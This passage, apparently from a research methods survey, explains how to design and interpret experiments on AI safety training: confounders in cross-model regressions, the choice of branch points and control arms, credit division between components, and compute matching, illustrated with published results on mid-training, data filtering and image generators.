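Adding release date to the regression helps only if the models are otherwise comparable. Parikh's study illustrates the difficulty, although it measured how closely each model's answers matched those of other models, which is not a safety outcome. Combining all developers could create a false trend if the newest releases happened to come from developers with unusually conventional models, so Parikh looked at release order within each developer's line. Newer models were more conventional, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and unusualness (p =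 0.042), but no general trend remained after controlling for whether a model was a flagship or a smaller, faster version.

Researchers can check a regression's estimate by using a false adoption date. They take only models from before the method existed, pretend that developers adopted it halfway through that period, and fit the regression again. If the later models appear to benefit from a method none of them used, general progress probably accounts for some of the original estimate too.

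### Measuring the effect of training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured one of these confounders without seeing anyone's training data. They studied capability, but their experiment is the best available template for a similar study of safety. They tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then compared models from before and after November 2023, when developers' technical reports were beginning to mention instruction data and benchmark-guided choices in pretraining.

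Their regression was

A = α max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, and N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one. The constant r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% for MMLU's four-option questions. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches the threshold cₑ, then rises in a straight line with slope α. The coefficient θ is the average difference in accuracy between newer and older models at equal compute. The researchers clustered the standard errors by model family.

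Newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, both statistically significant gaps. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data and tested it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. Both gaps shrank to about half a point, which was not significantly different from zero. Older models gained much more from the fine-tuning than newer ones, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

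They also recreated the gap by fine-tuning copies of the larger older models on the same kinds of data. The copies outscored the untouched originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Training both groups further removed the lead again.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Gap before equal training | Size of gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
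| Older models with and without added practice | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without added practice | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models, multiple-choice format | ARC | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older models, multiple-choice format | HellaSwag | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The last two rows come from a test of how question format affects scores. ARC, which contains school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are normally scored by taking the answer the model gives the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead on either. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to choose one, as MMLU does, newer models led by more than 11 points on both. Testing MMLU the way ARC and HellaSwag are normally tested reduced the newer models' lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. Newer models were better at multiple-choice questions but did not seem to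 know more.

In this format test, the MMLU gap between the groups nearly disappeared without any extra training. Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of examples could teach the older models something new and so hide a real difference, but that can't be the main reason the adjustment shrank the gap on MMLU. The evidence is weaker for GSM8K, which had no equivalent test.

Other choices made little difference. Moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024 left gaps of 5.6 to 7.4 points on MMLU and about 15 on GSM8K. Equal training reduced all of these gaps to 1.4 points or less. Giving the newer models their best learning rate, while the older ones kept the standard setting, changed the adjusted MMLU gap from −0.5 to 0.5. Experiments on 36 instruction-tuned and chat models gave similar results, which matters here because most safety benchmarks test chat models.

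The findings also apply to the capability score in a safety regression. Suppose that practice at benchmark tasks raises the capability score of every model with a safety method by half a unit, without making those models more capable. If safety rises by 6 points per unit of true capability, the regression will overestimate by 3 points how safe these models would be without the method. This lowers the method's estimated effect by 3 points, so a true effect of 5 points will appear as 2.

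### The causal assumptions

The regression shows that the gap disappeared after equal training. In an appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues set out what one must assume to conclude that training on the test task had caused it. They write T for the amount of such training, which nobody can observe directly, and assume

T = f(C) + φN + δ

A = g(C) + ψN + γT + η + ε

where f and g are functions of compute that consist of straight-line pieces in log C, η is a constant, and δ and ε are random noise. A model's date can affect its accuracy directly, through ψ, or indirectly, by changing how much it trains on the test task. The indirect effect is γφ.

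Equal fine-tuning sets T to the same value t for every model, so any remaining difference between newer and older models is the direct effect ψ. Each model's accuracy before fine-tuning minus its accuracy after equals γ(T − t) plus noise, because ψ cancels. Regressing this difference on N and compute therefore gives the indirect effect.

The estimated indirect effect was 7.1 points on MMLU (standard error 1.8) and 16.8 on GSM8K (3.2). The direct effects were −0.4 (0.9) and 0.0 (3.2). The MMLU result suggests that newer models have little, if any, other advantage on that benchmark. On GSM8K, the 95% interval for the direct effect runs from about −6 to +6 points, so newer models could still have a real advantage of several points in mathematics.

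The calculation requires fine-tuning until more practice no longer helps. Otherwise a model that had practised before would still be ahead, and T would not be equal. Practice after pretraining must also work much like practice during it. To support this, the researchers trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones by their compute and accuracy. It was right 64.6% of the time for MMLU and 73.9% for GSM8K. When they replaced the older models with fine-tuned copies, its accuracy fell to about 52%, close to guessing. The equations also assume that practice helps every model by the same amount per unit, but later evidence about base models casts doubt on this.

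Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that a small mathematics model's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark varied by more than 16% depending on which of four datasets supplied the 1,000 practice examples used to fine-tune it. They propose a different method that needs only one question with a known answer. The model practises by reinforcement learning, first on that question and then on the benchmark's other questions, where it is rewarded for giving its own most frequent answer.

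With this method, the average 27-point lead of several fine-tuned mathematics models over their shared base model almost disappeared. Models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, kept an advantage. The gains from training on another model's outputs may therefore remain after all models get equal practice, at least in mathematics.

### What equal safety training would measure

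Applying the adjustment to safety would mean giving every model the same safety fine-tuning before testing it. The test would then measure how safe the models become after that training, not how safe they already are. The researchers in the capability study wanted to remove the effect of training on the test task, but in a safety study, training on harmful requests is often the method being evaluated. Equal safety training could therefore remove the effect under study along with the bias.

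Suppose a model without the method scores 60 on safety and an otherwise identical model with it scores 80. After the same additional safety training, both score 90. The method raised the released model's score by 20 points, but it gives no lasting advantage to a developer who plans to apply the additional training anyway. A study should therefore report scores from both before and after that training.

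A narrower adjustment would give models practice at the test's format without teaching them what to refuse. For AgentHarm, which doesn't distinguish failure at a harmful task from refusal, every model could first practise using the same tools on harmless tasks. But even harmless fine-tuning can make a model less safe. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, also found that seemingly unimportant changes to the fine-tuning setup produced surprisingly different safety scores, so the adjustment could add enough variation to hide the effect it is supposed to reveal.

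Wang and Heckel's method would be a poor choice for safety. It rewards whatever the model does most often, so a model that usually complies with harmful requests would learn to comply more.

The full adjustment seems to be untried for safety. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues mention safety only in passing, noting that researchers interested in it might prefer to study models after specialised fine-tuning. *DataRx* (2026) comes closest, although it aimed to keep models safe while they learn a new task. It fine-tuned Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, and found that mixing randomly chosen examples from public safety datasets into the task data gave highly inconsistent results. The causal argument requires every model to reach the point where more training stops helping. If fine-tuning on safety data alone is also inconsistent, giving each model the same amount of data would not achieve this.

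The choice of benchmark adds to the uncertainty. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on GSM8K made it less harmful on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent. A researcher who tries the adjustment should use several safety datasets and benchmarks, and increase the amount of training until the scores level off.

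### The base model as a confounder

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s to fine-tune the 56 models. Comparing released models that share a base requires less. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* with data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had scores for 4,576 models on six benchmarks.

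One way to analyze a leaderboard is to treat each base model as a common cause of the abilities of all the models descended from it. If one base is better than another at both reasoning and mathematics, its fine-tuned versions will tend to be better at both. The two abilities will then correlate across the leaderboard even if improving one does nothing for the other. Differences between base models could also partly explain the correlations between capability and safety that Ren and colleagues measured.

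A model's base can be hard to identify because the leaderboard's column for it often lists a model that somebody has already fine-tuned. Jin and colleagues instead looked for known names and compared architectures and parameter counts, and they left a model unmatched when the evidence was weak. This gave them 3,360 models with a known base.

Principal component analysis of benchmark scores can give different components for models built on different bases. Across the whole leaderboard, three components explained about 97% of the variance, which suggests that three scores per model are enough. Jin and colleagues repeated the analysis within each of the eight most common bases. Five gave almost the same three components, with distances of at most 0.03 between them on a scale where 0 means identical. The components for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B were 0.23 to 0.36 away from those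 five. A single capability score across all bases can therefore weight the benchmarks wrongly for some of them.

Including models with other bases also made predictions worse. When the researchers hid some scores of models built on Qwen2.5-14B and predicted them, their errors were notably smaller when they used only models with that base than when they used the entire leaderboard.

The apparent effect of fine-tuning may depend on the base model too. A curve fitted across bases put fine-tuned models about 1.7 points below pretrained ones at equal compute on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. But compared with their own base, instruction-tuned models scored on average 3 to 6 points higher for Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B, and 2 points lower for Qwen2.5-7B. The two comparisons cover different sets of fine-tuned models, so the base may not explain the whole disagreement, but the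 disagreement is still a good reason to distrust the figure pooled across bases.

Within four of the bases (two Llama and two Qwen models), Jin and colleagues fitted a causal model in which general reasoning influences instruction following, which influences advanced mathematics. They tested part of it by fine-tuning several base models on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as length limits.

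| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 50 | 23 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 | 55 | 29 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 63 | 13 | 12 |

The IFEval gains are hard to interpret because the models trained on the benchmark's own prompts with GPT-4's answers, which combines two of the confounders described earlier. The MATH scores are more informative. The same training raised them by 3 to 5 points for the Qwen models and hardly changed them for the others, although some of that difference could be chance. Jin and colleagues recommend that fine-tuning studies name the exact base models their results apply to.

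They limit their causal conclusions to the four base models. When they added two smaller models, the links between instruction following and mathematics stayed much the same, but the first factor changed from general reasoning to a trade-off between reasoning and instruction following.

A safety regression can likewise use fixed effects for base models instead of developers. These control for the base's size and pretraining data, including any refusals in that data. The estimate can still include the effects of other fine-tuning choices, such as using a safety-trained teacher or prompts that resemble the benchmark. Someone who adds a safety method to Llama-3-8B has probably also picked more cautious example conversations than someone who turns the same base into an uncensored role-playing model.

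## Choosing where the two versions part and what the control receives

A researcher who trains both versions can give them the same teacher, filters and example conversations. What the experiment measures then depends on where the researcher branches the two versions and what the control arm receives after that point.

### The branch point

The earlier the two versions part, the more compute the experiment takes. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model in about an hour and a half on four graphics processors, while mid-training the same model on 198 million tokens took nine hours. Pretraining takes far more compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained each of their models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

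Branching at post-training takes the least compute and is enough to test a post-training method. But if the base model already refuses many harmful requests, a small effect could mean either that the method is weak or that it had little room to improve the model. Branching there also can't test a claim about pretraining data, because both versions were pretrained on the same data.

Branching at mid-training lets a researcher use much more safety data without repeating pretraining. The models are not yet assistants when this stage ends, so the researcher must decide when to test them. Testing right after mid-training may partly measure which version has learned to answer questions in the expected form. Testing after post-training shows how much of the difference remains, but any differences in the post-training data can also affect the result.

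Branching before pretraining lets the researcher control all the training data, which become the treatment. But it is hard to change only one thing about the data, because any text a filter removes must be replaced if both versions are to train on the same number of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out documents related to dangerous biology and trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text again. For one version, they also filled the gaps in the last phase of training with documents that a keyword search had flagged but a more careful classifier had approved. This kept the amount of scientific text about the same; otherwise, having less science in the training data could have explained part of the difference between the models.

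### What the control arm receives

Researchers commonly use four kinds of control, and each supports a different claim.

| What the control receives | What the difference measures | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | Everything the extra training taught | This model is safer after the training than before it |
| Equal training on neutral data | The safety content of the data | The safety data made the model safer, not just more training |
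| An older method at the same stage | The new method's advantage over the old one | Developers should prefer the new method |
| The full recipe minus one part | What that part adds to all the others | The finished recipe needs this part |

A control with no extra training is the checkpoint from before the intervention. Comparing it with the treated version helps a developer decide whether to release that version. The comparison is weak evidence about what caused any difference, because extra training on almost anything can change how a base model answers.

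Training the control on the same amount of neutral data separates the effect of the safety content from these side effects, if the neutral examples resemble the safety examples in length and format. The estimated effect can be larger than the before-and-after change. Suppose a checkpoint answers 60% of harmful requests safely. Training one copy on neutral data lowers this to 50%, as harmless fine-tuning sometimes does, and training another copy on safety data raises it to 70%. The estimated effect of the safety data is then 20 points, although the second copy is only 10 points safer than the original checkpoint.

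Using an older method as the control, as Yuan and colleagues did, helps a developer choose between the two methods. But the comparison is unfair if the older method had less data or less careful tuning.

Removing one part from a full recipe shows whether a developer could drop it from the finished product. The result does not measure the part's share of the total gain, though people often read it that way.

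### A mid-training experiment with several controls

Zhao and colleagues' experiment includes all four kinds of control. They started with about 185,000 prompts, 23% of them harmful. For each prompt, the base model wrote a document covering points such as the relevant facts and the possible consequences of answering, then some reasoning and an answer. It worked from a reference answer and a label marking the prompt as safe or unsafe, and another model rejected poor attempts. The base model then trained on the text it had written, about 200 million tokens.

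The researchers tested the models on nine safety benchmarks and nine utility benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. The averages below leave out two benchmarks of each kind because some training prompts came from the same sources.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4 | 8.4 | 29.8 | 58.6 |
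| Qwen3-4B | 34.1 | 6.6 | 47.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4 | 4.9 | 70.3 | 77.1 |

The control here is the untouched base model, so part of each gap may come from learning how to answer. Before mid-training, the smallest model solved 67.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, where a language model graded the answers. It scored only 23.7% on HellaSwag, where a program looked for the chosen option and random guessing among the four options would give 25%. The untouched 4B model scored 52.7% on GSM8K, lower than the smaller model. Both results suggest that the base models often failed to answer in the expected form. Every test question also came with a system prompt like those used in mid-training, and only the mid-trained models had practised with one.

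This problem could distort attack success in either direction. An untrained model may ramble instead of refusing, but most of the safety benchmarks used a grader that counts vague answers as harmless. That would make the base model look safer than it is.

In a later experiment on the 4B model, Zhao and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts in the mid-training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total amount of data fixed. The version with no harmful prompts therefore received as much mid-training as the others, all of it on general data. They tested each version on three safety benchmarks (HarmBench, AdvBench and WildJailbreak) and three utility benchmarks, and measured over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model turns down.

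| Qwen3-4B version | Average attack success | Average utility | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched base | 42.3 | 48.3 | Not reported |
| Mid-training without harmful prompts | 46.6 | 80.2 | 1.1 |
| Mid-training with 25% harmful prompts | 8.5 | 81.6 | 9.7 |
| Mid-training with only harmful prompts | 0.0 | 45.0 | 88.0 |

General-only mid-training raised utility by about 32 points, and including harmful prompts added only about one more. Without harmful prompts, attack success rose slightly. Learning how to answer could therefore explain most of the utility gain, but not the safety gain seen when harmful prompts were included.

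The evidence covers one model size and six benchmarks. One of those benchmarks, WildJailbreak, also supplied some of the training prompts, but the result holds on the other two safety benchmarks, where attack success averaged 29.4% without harmful prompts in training and 2.8% with them.

This control also leaves open why the method works. Zhao and colleagues argue that safety and general tasks share a reasoning structure, and that the method works because it trains on both together. Their general-only data used the same structure, including the discussion of consequences. The comparison therefore shows the effect of adding harmful prompts and their refusals, but provides little evidence about the effect of the structure itself.

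### The same data at another stage

Zhao and colleagues also used their reasoning data for supervised fine-tuning instead of mid-training. On the 4B model, this left average attack success at 22.8%, the same as fine-tuning on an ordinary set of reasoning examples. Mid-training on the same data lowered it to 7.5%. They conclude that the training stage matters as well as the data.

However, both versions started from the same base model and neither received any later training, so the difference between the stages must come from how the model was trained. In the mid-training stage, the model learns to predict the prompts as well as the answers, reads examples packed together, and goes through the data once. In the standard fine-tuning stage, it learns to predict only the answers, reads each example separately, and goes through the data three times. The experiment does not show which of these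 settings matters.

The main average, which did not change, excludes the WildJailbreak benchmark, where fine-tuning on the reasoning data reduced attack success from 73.3% to 3.3%. On JailbreakHub, another collection of jailbreaks, attack success rose from 39.8% to 44.8%. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model safer mainly on prompts like those it had trained on. For the mid-trained version, attack success was 28.7% on WildJailbreak and 9.7% on JailbreakHub, so its safety carried over to unfamiliar prompts much better.

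### Older methods and later fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues took alternative data for the mid-training stage from two earlier projects. For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues rewrote harmful web pages and added examples of refusals. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) inserts synthetic documents into an existing training mix to make a model better behaved, and describes this as a complement to post-training. Zhao and colleagues trained copies of each base model on either about 2.7 billion tokens from *Safety Pretraining* or 1.3 billion tokens from *Alignment Pretraining*.

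They then fine-tuned every version on one of three mixtures of about 10,000 examples: half safety and half general, safety only, or general only. The table gives average attack success for the half-and-half and general-only mixtures.

| Training before fine-tuning | 1.7B, mixed | 1.7B, general | 4B, mixed | 4B, general | 8B, mixed | 8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 26.3 | 10.8 | 13.6 | 12.6 | 11.6 |
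| Data from Maini and colleagues | 12.4 | 37.1 | 7.7 | 17.3 | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Data from *Alignment Pretraining* | 12.3 | 28.0 | 7.3 | 14.5 | 4.6 | 18.0 |
| Safety mid-training | 8.9 | 11.2 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

When fine-tuning included safety examples, the new method beat the better of the two alternatives by only 1 to 3 points, and by just 0.3 points for the 4B model on the safety-only mixture. When fine-tuning contained only general examples, it led by 7 to 17 points, and both alternatives had higher attack success than models with no safety mid-training.

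Those last results don't by themselves show that the older data do harm, because the versions also differed in their fine-tuning data. The base models and the models with the new method each learned from examples they had written themselves, while the versions with the older data learned from examples written by a model that had already received the new safety mid-training. The versions with the older data also trained in smaller batches, of 16 examples instead of 64. The amounts of mid-training data were very unequal too, although the older methods had more.

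A fairer test of whether the safety gain lasts uses the same teacher for both arms. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned base and mid-trained models on examples written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Averaged over the three mixtures, mid-training lowered attack success from 20.8% to 11.9% on the 1.7B model, from 26.2% to 9.4% on the 4B model and from 12.6% to 6.7% on the 8B model. The gain also largely survived reinforcement learning. Training the 4B model on general tasks, with no reward for safety, left it 13.2 points less safe than mixed training did when it started from the base version, but only 1.4 points less safe when it started from the mid-trained version.

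None of these later comparisons includes the general-only mid-trained model. Before fine-tuning, it was no safer than the base, but it was better at reasoning and answering, which might have helped it learn from the safety examples that followed. A researcher repeating the study should fine-tune that version too.

### Dividing the credit between two components

A recipe usually has several parts, and a developer may want to know how much each contributed. Removing one part can't show this. Suppose, for example, that a recipe has two parts, A and B, and a researcher trains all four possible versions and measures how often each gives an unsafe answer.

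| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 40% | 25% |
| With A | 20% | 15% |

Together, components A and B lower the unsafe rate by 25 points. Adding A lowers it by 20 points if the model has neither component, but by only 10 if it already has B. Adding B lowers it by 15 points without A and 5 with A.

Removing A from the full recipe therefore reduces the gain by 10 points, and removing B reduces it by 5. These reductions add up to 15 points, which leaves 10 of the 25 unexplained. Testing each component alone overcounts the gain, because the two results add up to 35 points.

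The reason is that A and B partly do the same job. If neither ever undoes the other's work, then out of 100 harmful prompts, 10 get a safe answer only because of A, 5 only because of B, and 10 would get one from either. A removal test misses those last 10 because the remaining component still handles them. Testing each component alone counts them twice.

One solution is to average over the two orders in which the components could have been added:

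A: (20 + 10)/2 = 15 points

B: (15 + 5)/2 = 10 points

The credits now add up to 25. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It divides credit but doesn't predict how much either component would help a particular developer. A developer who already uses B should expect A to add 10 points, while one who uses neither should expect 20.

A single removal test can't narrow down A's average credit much. Suppose nobody had trained the version with A alone, and we knew only the other three rates. A's average credit would be 5 points if A alone had left the unsafe rate at 40%, and 17.5 points if A alone had lowered it to 15%. In both cases, removing A from the full recipe raises the unsafe rate by 10 points.

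The remedy is to train every combination, but each extra component doubles the number of versions, so two components need four and five need 32. A researcher who can't train that many can still train four: the full recipe, the recipe without the component in question, that component alone, and the plain control. Comparing these shows how much the component's value depends on the rest of the recipe as a whole.

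In Zhao and colleagues' removal tests on the 4B model, the separate effects again add up to less than the total. Across all nine safety benchmarks, their full method lowered attack success from 37.3% to 8.0%, a reduction of 29.3 points. They then removed one element of the reasoning structure at a time. Attack success rose by 2.7 points without the analysis of intent, by 1.0 without the relevant knowledge and by 4.3 without the consequences, for a total of 8 points. The other 21 could come from overlap among the three elements, or from something every version kept, such as the refusals.

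The small average for knowledge also reflects mixed results. Removing knowledge made the model safer on six of the nine benchmarks and less safe on three, with the largest increases on WildJailbreak and JailbreakHub. Utility fell much more clearly, from 74.4 to 65.0.

In another test, the researchers left out the documents and trained only on the reasoning and answers. After fine-tuning, the 4B model had an attack success rate of 5.5%, compared with 5.9% with the documents included. They infer that the reasoning is the main source of the gains, but no version in the comparison was trained on the documents alone, which might have worked almost as well. The test does show that a developer could leave the documents out and roughly halve the training data.

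### Experiments that branch before pretraining

In an early comparison of pretraining and fine-tuning, cited by Maini and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues (2023) trained models with around 100 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. They labelled the training text with human preference scores so that the labels could later steer the models' output. These models produced less toxic text than models that were fine-tuned instead. The control used a different method at a later stage of training, so the result concerns both when and how to intervene.

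Maini and colleagues built on this work with a model of 1.7 billion parameters. They filtered 600 billion tokens of web text by safety score. They also rewrote harmful pages to explain the harm, adding 100 billion tokens, and turned the worst pages into refusal dialogues and moral lessons. They tagged potentially unsafe passages so that a search procedure could use the tag to steer the finished model away from similar text. Attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time without these measures and 8.4% with them. General benchmark scores held up, although the model refused somewhat more harmless requests.

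That 30-point reduction is the effect of the whole package, so a developer who copied only the filter could not expect the same result. The package is also not purely a change to training, because the search procedure runs when the model generates text.

O'Brien and colleagues tested a narrower change. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, and each trained on 550 billion tokens. The control trained on unfiltered text. The strongest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. This excluded 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in the last phase. They measured the result with multiple-choice questions about biology, a proxy for the knowledge needed to build a weapon.

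The filtered models knew much less of this material and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biothreat-related text. The models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the comparison models with post-training safeguards. This resistance matters most for open models, since anyone can download and retrain them.

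The experiment gives good evidence that filtering keeps a model ignorant of a subject, which is only one kind of safety. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. They also had no formal instruction training, so the results don't show how an assistant built on them would respond to harmful requests.

### Varying the amount of unsafe data

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on several amounts of unsafe material, rather than comparing filtered data with unfiltered data. Their figures may not carry over to language models. Among 17 released generators, the share of unsafe images rose by about 6 percentage points a year, but they could not tell why because the generators had different set-ups and undisclosed training data. They therefore trained their own 1.2-billion-parameter model on collections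 of up to about 8 million images, using the same architecture and settings for every version.

The researchers gave each finished model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them written to elicit unsafe images. They then fine-tuned the models on about 3,000 attractive images, none of which their four safety classifiers flagged as unsafe, and tested them again.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output | Unsafe output after fine-tuning |
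|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

More unsafe training data led to more unsafe output, with most of the increase at low doses. On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, every model produced unsafe images only about 1% of the time, so a benchmark of everyday requests would have missed the effect.

The intermediate doses and a repeat with a second training seed both help to show that the relationship isn't a fluke. When Friedrich and colleagues retrained the 0%, 1.2% and 9.6% versions, the final rates for the two seeds differed by at most 0.4 points, compared with a gap of about 10 points between the cleanest and the most contaminated data.

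The researchers also tried to separate the effect of the proportion of unsafe images from the effect of their number. When they put the original collection's 96,000 unsafe images into a collection of only 1 million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. But every model trained for the same number of steps, so the model with the smaller collection also trained on each unsafe image about eight times as often. To check whether this repetition mattered, they trained another model, with 0.6% unsafe data, for twice as long. Its unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. This supports their view that it is the proportion that matters, although they ran that check with only one seed.

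The 0% version is less neutral than it sounds. To make it, Friedrich and colleagues removed the images that one classifier labeled unsafe. When they removed everything that any of four classifiers flagged, unsafe output fell further, to 13.6%. Replacing the synthetic training images with real photographs that had passed the original filter raised unsafe output to 23.1%, which is 6.5 points above the 0% version, although neither collection had any detected unsafe images. That gap is larger than the one between the filtered and original data. A control arm therefore has to match the treated arm in data source as well as safety label.

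Friedrich and colleagues also trained the four versions needed to divide credit between two components, filtering and SafeCLIP. SafeCLIP is a variant of the text encoder CLIP that its makers had trained to ignore unsafe content. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that guide the image generator.

| | Original data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| SafeCLIP | 13.0% | 9.6% |

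The order in which the two components are added hardly matters here. Filtering lowers the unsafe rate by 3.8 points with CLIP and 3.4 with SafeCLIP, while SafeCLIP lowers it by 5.5 points on the original data and 5.1 on the filtered data. On average, filtering accounts for 3.6 points and SafeCLIP for 5.3. Removing either component from the full recipe would have given nearly the same estimate of its effect, but the researchers could know that only after training all four versions.

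The choice of starting point still matters. Friedrich and colleagues also report a total reduction from 20.6% to 9.6%, but the 20.6% figure comes from a model with a different encoder, T5-Gemma. Switching to ordinary CLIP isn't a safety intervention, yet it accounts for 2.1 of those 11 points.

Fine-tuning on safe images made all four models less safe, and it had the largest effect on the cleanest one. The gap between the 0% and 9.6% versions shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. The researchers suggest that the models may have become better at producing realistic images, including unsafe ones. A developer who tested only the pretrained models would have overestimated how much safer filtering made the final model.

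## Matching compute, data and tuning effort

After choosing a branch point and a control, the researcher has to decide what resources each arm gets. Papers often report that two arms had "matched compute", which usually means equal training compute. But these arms can still differ in the resources used to produce their data, how carefully researchers tuned them, or how long the finished models reason before answering. Which of these to equalise depends on the claim the comparison is meant to support.

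### Operations, tokens and examples

Researchers measure training computation in operations, which are single multiplications or additions. For each token a model reads or writes, it does about one multiplication and one addition with each of its N parameters, so processing T tokens takes about 2NT operations. During training, calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4NT more, for a total of about 6NT. Ren and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the computation used to train released models.

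Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 million tokens, roughly the size of the largest run in *Safety Mid-Training*, therefore takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁸) = 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Equalising operations is right when a sceptic could say that the treated model simply had more training. If both arms start from one base model and go through their data once, equal tokens give equal operations. The two measures differ when one arm repeats its data or when a method uses reinforcement learning. Suppose a model writes eight attempts at each prompt and trains on all of them. For each token of answer length, this takes 8 × (2 + 6) = 64 operations per parameter, compared with 6 for training once on a single ready-made answer.

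Using equal numbers of examples is a looser match. If a refusal takes 50 tokens and a reasoned answer takes 1,000, then training on 10,000 reasoned answers takes twenty times as much computation as training on 10,000 refusals. It is still right to match the number of examples when they are the scarce resource, for instance because experts write them by hand.

The number of training examples can change a result a great deal. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tell a model that a harmful prompt is harmful and ask it to refuse. A safety classifier discards any unsafe answers, and the model then trains on its own refusals without the instruction. A rival method, SafePath, trains a model to begin its reasoning about harmful prompts with a sentence about putting safety first. SafePath's original recipe uses 400 examples, while ThinkSafe takes its prompts from a dataset of 40,000. The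 researchers first tested SafePath with its original settings, then retrained it on ThinkSafe's prompts.

| Qwen3-8B version | Harmful answers, mean of three benchmarks | Over-refusal | Mean of all four rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety fine-tuning | 26.0% | 0.4% | 19.57% |
| SafePath, original settings | 27.1% | 1.2% | 20.65% |
| SafePath, same prompts as ThinkSafe | 14.7% | 2.0% | 11.50% |
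| ThinkSafe | 5.6% | 1.2% | 4.50% |

ThinkSafe led SafePath by about 16 points on the overall mean with the original settings, and by 7 points once SafePath was trained on the same prompts. The smaller figure is the better estimate of what ThinkSafe adds, although it comes from one model. Lee and colleagues did not repeat this check for three other methods, each trained on only 1,000 examples.

More data alone is not enough to make a model safer, though. SafeChain, another competing method, used the same 40,000-example dataset with answers from a much larger teacher, but the model it trained became less safe, with an overall mean of 29.44%.

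Even with matched prompts, the retrained SafePath learns from far fewer tokens than ThinkSafe, because it learns only a short opening for each harmful prompt, while ThinkSafe learns a whole chain of reasoning and a refusal. Removing that difference would turn SafePath into another method.

### The cost of producing the data

Many safety methods train on text that one model generates and another checks. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model in the example generates its own 200 million tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter judge processes them once.

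| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the text | 2 × 8 billion × 200 million | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Judging the text | 2 × 32 billion × 200 million | 12.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Training on the text | 6 × 8 billion × 200 million | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Total | | 25.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The judge uses more operations than the training does. A control arm that trains on 200 million tokens of existing text would match the treated arm's training compute but use only three-eighths of its total compute. With the same total compute, the control could train on about 533 million tokens. The smaller control is better for learning what the safety content does, because both arms see the same amount of text. The larger one is more useful to a developer choosing whether to use that compute for safety data or for more ordinary training.

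These figures assume the model uses every parameter for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N should count only the active ones. The figures also leave out the compute used to read the prompts and the part of the computation that grows with the length of a passage. They assume the judge writes only a brief verdict and rejects nothing. If it rejected half of the text, the model would have to write 400 million tokens to keep 200 million, and the total would rise to 41.6 × 10¹⁸.

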